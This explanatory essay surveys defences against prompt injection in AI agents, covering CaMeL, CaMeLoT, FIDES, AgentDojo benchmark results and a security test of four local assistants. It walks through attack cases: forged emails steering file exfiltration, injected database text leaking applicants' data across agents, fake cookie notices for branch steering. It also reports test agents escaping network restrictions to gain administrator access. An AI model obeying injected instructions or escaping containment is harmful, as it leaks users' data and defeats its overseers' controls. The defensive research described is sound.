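CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a written program with labels on data. It builds on the dual-model design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to read Priya's latest email and send the document she wants to the address she gives. A privileged model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

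```
email = latest_email(sender="Priya")
wanted = quarantined_model("Which file, and what address?", email)
file = open_file(wanted.name)
send_email(to=wanted.address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never reads. A second, quarantined model reads the email. This model has no tools and can only fill in a form with a file name and an address.

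Suppose an outsider forged the email and added an instruction to delete the week's messages. The program contains no deletion step, and the quarantined model can't add one. This property, which security engineers call control-flow integrity, holds however persuasive the email is, whereas the resistance a model learns in training depends on the email's wording.

The forged email can still change the values the program uses. The quarantined model might fill in the name of the payroll file and the outsider's address, and the program would then open the file and try to send it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits CaMeL's developers with finding this flaw in the original dual-model design.

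CaMeL deals with it by labelling every value with its source and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they are tags on data and not the unforgeable references Hardy meant. In this example, the interpreter labels the address as coming from an outside email, and the file as readable only by the manager and the accountants. Before the interpreter runs the last line, a policy function checks whether the recipient is one of the file's permitted readers. The recipient is not, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the manager. If Priya had really written to ask for a public brochure, the check would have passed, because anyone may read a public brochure.

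### AgentDojo results and lost tasks

Much of the evidence about CaMeL comes from *AgentDojo*, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as writing that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. This claim is about security, since CaMeL doesn't complete every task. According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this type reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

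The policies can account for much of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of the benchmark's banking tasks it completed. A developer who leaves the checks off keeps the fixed plan but loses the protection against corrupted values.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, on newer models, using both fixed attacks and attacks it generated. Attack success rates were mostly below 3%, compared with 50.4% for the fixed attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of ordinary tasks completed varied widely with the model.

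Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based defences. Researchers score the protected agent on tasks it finishes without human approval, but let the undefended agent act unchecked. Real products often ask the user before a consequential action. When Kolluri's team added this requirement, labels reduced the number of approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the agent needed approval only for actions the policy didn't automatically allow.

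Scores under attack can mislead for a different reason. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the agent needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. An agent that ignores the injection still can't pay, so its failure isn't evidence that the defence made it less useful.

### Gaps in CaMeL and later repairs

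CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do half a job before the interpreter stops it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a map of every path it could take and uses a standard verifier to look for a path that breaks a rule. One rule lets an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team approves. If some path lacks the approval step, the verifier returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program.

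Another gap appears when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and an attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

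The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and for untrusted data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The flaw therefore made little difference in the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could exploit it. The repair covers only agents that report to one coordinator, so it wouldn't protect the email assistant from another firm's assistant, which could deliberately mislabel its data.

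Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL's label tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes the variable, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would need a program with this structure, so the leak makes CaMeL's guarantee incomplete but is unlikely to be exploited. The researchers built an alternative and used a proof checker to prove that its label tracking is sound. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

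### Four products tested like operating systems

Few agents that people can install today have protection as strict as CaMeL's. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source assistants that run on a user's computer and can install add-on skills. OpenClaw is the original and has the most features. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a small core codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

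The researchers wrote 16 attacks and grouped them by the operating-system protection that should stop each one. The attacker was either another person allowed to message the agent or someone who had written a malicious skill. Each test started from a clean virtual machine, where a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All four agents ran on the open model Qwen3.5-122B, with default or recommended settings. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each product succeeded.

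| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled use of tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the agent or its tools | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside contact | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
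| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes restrict the files and programs that an agent can reach. In the three products that used one, only 2 of 15 sandbox attacks succeeded. But every product let one user extract another user's data and would message strangers on an attacker's behalf. NemoClaw's container protects the computer from the agent but does little to protect users from one another.

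The results show that these products left out many standard protections, not that the protections fail. Some of the faults came from ordinary immature code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit checked for one dangerous command but missed most of the ways to write it.

Reruns by Pirch and colleagues suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal when the surrounding software is weak, although they conclude that it has little effect on many of the attacks. When they replaced Qwen with GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, while those on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. They barely adapted their attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably do better. By contrast, IronClaw's sandbox blocked the same four attacks with every model they tried.

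### Vague requests and changing tasks

A monitor can enforce only the policy it has. The developer of a phone app lists its permissions once, because the app does a fixed job. An agent's job changes with each request, so the right permissions change too. To write a policy for "answer anything simple", someone has to decide which messages are simple and which facts are too sensitive to include in a reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating ordinary language into exact rules as an open problem, because no procedure can fully check a rule against an ambiguous sentence.

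A language model could write the policy. If the model reads only the manager's request, a stranger's email can't influence it. But it may still misjudge what the manager wants and write a policy that is too loose to stop attacks or too strict to allow legitimate work.

Tasks can also change midway. If a caterer replies that orders must now go through an online form, a person would fill it in, but an assistant with a fixed plan has to stop. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, and they manage it by identifying the code's source and restricting what it can do. But a language model has no equally reliable record of which text led to an action.

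FIDES, a Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, offers a compromise. It lets its planning model choose to read untrusted text, but then treats everything the model produces as untrusted and restricts the model's later actions. These restrictions can soon become burdensome. Because a language model mixes all its inputs, the system can only safely assume that every label in the prompt also applies to the output. After a morning of reading email, almost everything the assistant writes might count as both private and untrusted.

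Agents that operate a screen need even more flexibility, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the privileged model therefore plans in advance for many possible screens. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

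### Approvals and false information

When a policy can't clear an action, the system usually asks the user, who may be busy or tired. CaMeL's developers warn of "user fatigue", in which people who see too many requests approve them all. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a careful user could still miss data hidden in invisible characters.

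Asking users for approval less often should help. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text, so a user who trusts an email with ten tasks can approve it once instead of ten times. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. But the measurements assume that users approve correctly and that nobody is attacking. A user who hastily vouches for a malicious email also approves everything the agent does because of it.

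Some attacks need no forbidden action, as when the assistant pays an invoice that carries an attacker's account number. One of the rules in *CaMeLoT* would stop this payment:

always: if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data

But the rule would also block payment of every legitimate invoice that arrives by email. The firm could keep a separate list of suppliers' account numbers so that the monitor could verify the recipient. The amount would still come from the invoice, so a person would have to confirm it, or the firm would have to relax the rule for small sums.

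Even such a rule is hard to write for actions on a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is displayed at that position. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes an attack called branch steering, in which false information makes the agent take a branch that its plan already allows. Nearly every web plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement that takes the agent to the attacker's site when clicked. The researchers added cross-checks between the screenshot and the page's code, and between two different models, but they also designed attacks to get past each check.

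### Better rules or better models?

The main argument for rules enforced outside the model is that they work even when nobody can predict what the model will do. Willison says a detector that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of software security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. People can also read a rule and verify it with a proof. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that tightening a correctly enforced policy never allows something that was previously forbidden, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

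Those who put more weight on better models can argue that rules can't capture some of the judgments an agent has to make. Only something that understands an email can tell a reasonable request for a brochure from a suspicious one. A trained model can also follow a helpful instruction that wasn't in the original plan, as the model trained with SecPO did in AgentDyn. The OpenClaw results show that a stronger model gives some protection even to badly built software.

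Another objection is that very capable models will break out of whatever contains them. In 2026, OpenAI described an incident in which agents in its internal tests, with some safeguards switched off, used a shared software-download service to get around network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to violations of security principles, since the download service had more network access than it needed and nobody had checked every route through it. That diagnosis is plausible, but the incident also shows how hard it is to apply those principles to every part of a large system. A model that doesn't try to escape would reduce the danger.

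The two sides agree more than they appear to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and objects only to relying on training alone. Anthropic, which trains its models to resist injection, also gives Claude Code permission rules and an optional sandbox. Better models also lose less performance under strict rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol reduced the number of tasks completed only modestly for the strongest models, and more for weaker ones.

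The remaining dispute is over how much a firm should let an agent do when only the model's judgement can prevent harm. The answer can vary by action. The office manager's firm could use a fixed rule to keep payroll files inside the company and let a well-trained model decide who gets a brochure.
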